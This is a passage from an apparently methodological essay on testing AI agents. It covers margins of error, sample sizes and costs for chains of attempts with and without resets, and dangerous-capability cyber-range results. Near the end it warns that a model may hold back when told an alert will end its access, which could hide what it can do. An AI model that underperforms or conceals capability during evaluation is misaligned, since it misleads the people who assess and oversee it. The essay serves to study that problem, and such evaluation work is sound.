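The rule still needs checking against real behaviour. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every domain. The tester then reports whether the agents' ranking stays the same. This check may still understate the effect of a failure, because paid participants have a reason to finish a conversation that an annoyed customer could abandon.

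### How many chains a test needs

Testers should calculate margins of error from the number of chains, not the number of attempts. The third attempt in a chain happens only because the first two failed, and its result may depend on their effects. Yeon and colleagues use the same reasoning when they count a run of up to ten tool choices as one trial.

In the invented example, the 100 chains without resets contain 211 attempts. The 54% success rate has a 95% margin of about ±10 percentage points when calculated from the 100 chains. Using the 211 attempts instead would shrink the margin to ±7 points without any new evidence. The success rate on second attempts is 15% ± 9 points, based on only the 60 chains that included one.

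Detecting the difference between 66% with resets and 54% without would take about 260 chains per group, or almost 1,100 attempts in total, if the two groups were independent. This assumes the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The paired design needs far fewer, because only the tasks on which the two series disagree affect the comparison. If the agent solves 18% of tasks only with resets and 6% only without, the number of tasks is roughly

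7.85 × (0.18 + 0.06) / 0.12² ≈ 131

where 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% requirements and 0.12 is the difference to detect. With the shared first attempts, that makes about 410 attempts. A difference half as large, with the same amount of disagreement, would need four times as many tasks.

Repeating a few tasks many times is not a good substitute. Milletarì and Kundu divide the uncertainty in an average score into differences between tasks and luck within each task. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average is

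(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and w is the average variance of a single run. More runs reduce only the second term. If success rates average 54% and have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, one chain on each of 130 tasks gives a margin of about ±9 points. Ten chains on each of 13 tasks give about ±18, although the number of chains is the same.

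Agents must also succeed often enough for a penalty to make a difference. Ghifiardi compared 20 matched sets of sessions. The agent reached its goal in all 20 when the system had a known weakness, and in none when the system had a repair, with or without the automatic block. Because the agent never succeeded against the repair alone, the study couldn't show whether adding the block prevented anything. Short trial runs can identify tasks that are too hard or too easy before the main test begins.

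Cost is a serious objection to measuring small effects. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the full 500-task benchmark per agent, and that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. A test of lasting effects would be more affordable on tasks where failures probably do a lot of damage, because large differences can be detected with fewer chains.

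Chains also take longer, because their attempts have to run one after another, while attempts with resets can run in parallel. On AISI's hardest cyber range, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, a chain of five attempts would take more than three days.

Long chains of attempts are also more likely to hit a technical fault in the test itself. In Anthropic's strictest set-up for Terminal-Bench, such faults caused 5.8% of attempts to fail. At that rate, a chain of five attempts would have a 26% chance of at least one such fault. In the most generous set-up, the rate was 0.5% and the chance would be 2.5%.

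Kang and colleagues repeat an attempt only if a technical fault spoiled it, and they record these faults separately from the agent's own failures. In a chain, restarting from the beginning would give the agent a new first attempt. The tester should instead save the environment before every attempt and, after a fault, return to the last saved state.

### Two figures for dangerous abilities

A low score in a test with penalties could make a dangerous model look safe. In the earlier example of an attacker with ten attempts, the chance of success was 97% if failures had no consequences and 46% if half of them ended the attacker's access. A developer that held back any model more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts would hold this one back based on the first figure but release it based on the second.

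The figure with resets is more accurate for attackers who can rehearse on a good copy of the target, or who will settle for any of a large number of organisations. The figure without resets is more accurate for attackers who have a single target and face defenders who respond. Reporting only this lower figure means assuming that every attacker is in that position.

The figure with resets can be the lower one, because a failed attempt can leave something useful behind. When Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's 32-step range in three of ten attempts, it averaged 22 steps over all ten. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, and the resets discarded that progress. In an unmonitored network, an attacker could have continued from that point, and the second attempt might have been easier than the first. A tester can't calculate one figure from the other without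 knowing how much progress survives and how often defenders remove it.

In April, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but the harder range it used later had no response team. Reporting paired figures for the same model on a defended network is still a proposal.

For these assessments, the tester also has to make sure that a model's caution doesn't hide what it can do. A model may hold back if it has been told that an alert will end its access, but a determined user could instruct it to continue anyway. Some runs should therefore include that instruction, both with and without resets.
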